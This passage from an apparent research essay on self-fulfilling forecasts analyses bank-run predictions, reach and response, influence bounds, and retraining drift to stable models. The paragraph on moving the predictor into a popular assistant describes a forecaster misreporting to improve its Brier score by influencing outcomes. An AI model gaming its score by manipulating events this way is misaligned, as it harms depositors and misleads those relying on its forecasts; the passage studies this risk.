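Direct measurement matters most for predictors that model their own influence by forecasting what will happen once people have seen the forecast. Researchers can study these systems safely with past events, which can't respond to a forecast, or with simulated readers, whose responses affect nobody. If there are several fixed points, meaning forecasts that would each come true if published, researchers can see which one a system chooses without causing harm such as a bank run.

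Such an experiment stops being harmless once someone who can affect a real event sees the forecast. Reach is measured as a share of the people whose actions matter, so the number of readers can be misleading. If the only reader is the official who decides whether to rescue a bank, reach is 100%. The developer's own executives count as readers too. One of Alexander's reviewers, who had very little inside information, suggested that AI companies already make strategic decisions on the advice of unreleased models.

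Researchers can calculate a forecast's maximum effect beforehand by assuming that every reader believes it completely. The maximum change in the event's probability is reach × response × the distance from the base probability to the far end of the scale. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 depositors see the forecasts, the response is 0.8 and the base probability is 30%, the maximum is 0.001 × 0.8 × 70, or about 0.06 percentage points. The experiment is then safe unless the bank is near a tipping point or readers pass the forecast on. Schumer's letter about IndyMac, for example, reached depositors who were not its intended readers.

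Moving the same predictor into a popular assistant raises its influence and its incentive to misuse that influence. At an α of 0.12, misreporting can improve a forecaster's expected Brier score on this bank by at most 0.0008. Doubling α to 0.24 raises that maximum to 0.0044. A company could estimate α before release from the size of the assistant's existing audience, the weight that test readers give the forecasts, and a cautious guess at how much people will act on them.

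Retraining creates a further risk when a developer keeps correcting the forecast to match what happened after the last one. In the drift model, each round leaves a share α of the previous error. If α is 0.24, an error of 50 points falls to 12 and then to about 3. If α is 0.9, it falls only to 45 and then to about 40, and the bank remains much more likely to fail than it would be without the forecasts.

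Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general theorem that repeatedly retraining a predictive model leads to one stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is well behaved. A stable model fits the data that its own release produces, so the developer sees no reason in those data to change it, even if a different model would have led to fewer errors or fewer bank runs. The newspaper's 90% forecast is stable in this sense. The developer would see accurate forecasts in every round, and would have to withhold some forecasts to learn how many bank runs the published ones had caused.
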